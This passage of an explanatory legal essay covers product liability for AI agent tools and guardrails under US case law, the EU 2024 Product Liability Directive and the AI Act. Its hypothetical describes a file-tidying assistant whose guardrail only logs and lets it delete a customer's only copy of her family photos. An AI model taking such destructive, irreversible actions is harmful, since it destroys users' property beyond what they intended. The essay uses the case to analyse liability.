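This broke with the 1965 edition, which let sellers assume that people would read and heed a warning. Courts still differ. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a tyre exploded after a mechanic mounted it on the wrong size of rim despite a prominent warning label. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design was available. In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corp.* (1999), a federal appeals court applying Maryland law rejected the claim of a man who had removed a saw's guards despite clear warnings.

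The cases also differ because the saw's owner removed the guards it came with. A guardrail that ships in logging mode is more like a saw sold with its guards unattached in the box and instructions for fitting them in the manual.

These rules apply less clearly to software, because the *Restatement* defines products mainly as tangible goods. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed, but this early ruling did not decide whether the app was defective.

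### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) classifies software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless.

The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, although a substantial software update after that date could make an older product count as new.

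Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's labelling and instructions, but the directive's introduction states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The introduction also counts some misuse as foreseeable, such as mistakes machinery users make through "a lack of concentration". A court could apply the same reasoning to a user who approves an agent's hundredth command without reading it.

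The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data that they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover data leaks or deleted company databases. Many of the harms that guardrails and agent tools cause therefore fall under other laws, such as data protection or contract law.

#### Open-source frameworks

The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository doesn't by itself count as commercial. The supply is commercial if developers charge for the software, or if they take personal data in exchange and use it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

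A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. The law thus puts the risk on the deployer or product maker, as many framework developers argue it should. Under the AI Act, suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing to give the provider the information and help it needs. The Act similarly exempts suppliers of open-source tools from this requirement, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

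### A guardrail that only logs

Suppose that in January 2027 a company starts selling a home assistant that tidies files on customers' computers. The assistant uses a guardrail library in its default logging mode. The guardrail detects a command that will delete a customer's only copy of her family photos, records a failed check and lets the command run. The manual explains how to turn on blocking.

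The AI Act's high-risk rules would not apply, because tidying files is not a high-risk use. They would apply from December 2027 if the same guardrail were part of a new system for ranking job applicants. The log would then help the provider meet Article 12, but it would not satisfy Article 9(5) if blocking were feasible and would reduce the risk.

The customer could make a claim under the EU directive because the assistant destroyed her photos, which were personal data. The manual would not protect the company from liability if the court found the assistant otherwise defective. The directive also requires courts to consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as a smoke alarm, failed to fulfil that purpose. Her lawyer would compare the guardrail to a smoke alarm that detects a fire but only logs it. The company could reply that this mode is meant to record problems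 and that blocking produces too many false alarms.

Even if she won, she might receive little. The directive covers material losses, including the cost of recovering data, and leaves compensation for distress to national law.

Nobody read the log in time to save the photos, but it could still decide the lawsuit. It would probably help her more than the company, because it proves that the software recognised the dangerous command before running it. If she presented a plausible case, a court could order the company to disclose the log. If the company refused, the court would presume that the assistant was defective. The court would also presume a defect if a product had no means of keeping logs that the law required for safety.

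The library's maker may fall under the open-source exemption. If not, it could escape liability as a component maker by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product. It could argue that the assistant's maker caused the defect by leaving the guardrail in logging mode, but this defence is weaker when the problem came from the library's own default.

### What courts have yet to decide

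The texts establish that software is a product under the new EU directive and that a contract can't exclude a company's liability to an injured person. The statement that warnings don't cure a defect is nearly as firm, although it appears in the directive's introduction, which guides judges but isn't binding.

No court has applied the new directive or the postponed AI Act articles, because none of them is in effect. Judges will have to decide whether a permission prompt is part of a product's design or only a warning, and whether a deployer can "monitor" a system without opening its logs. They will also have to decide when a company that gives away a framework to attract paying customers is engaged in commercial activity. That last question matters most to toolmakers because it determines whether the directive covers their defaults.
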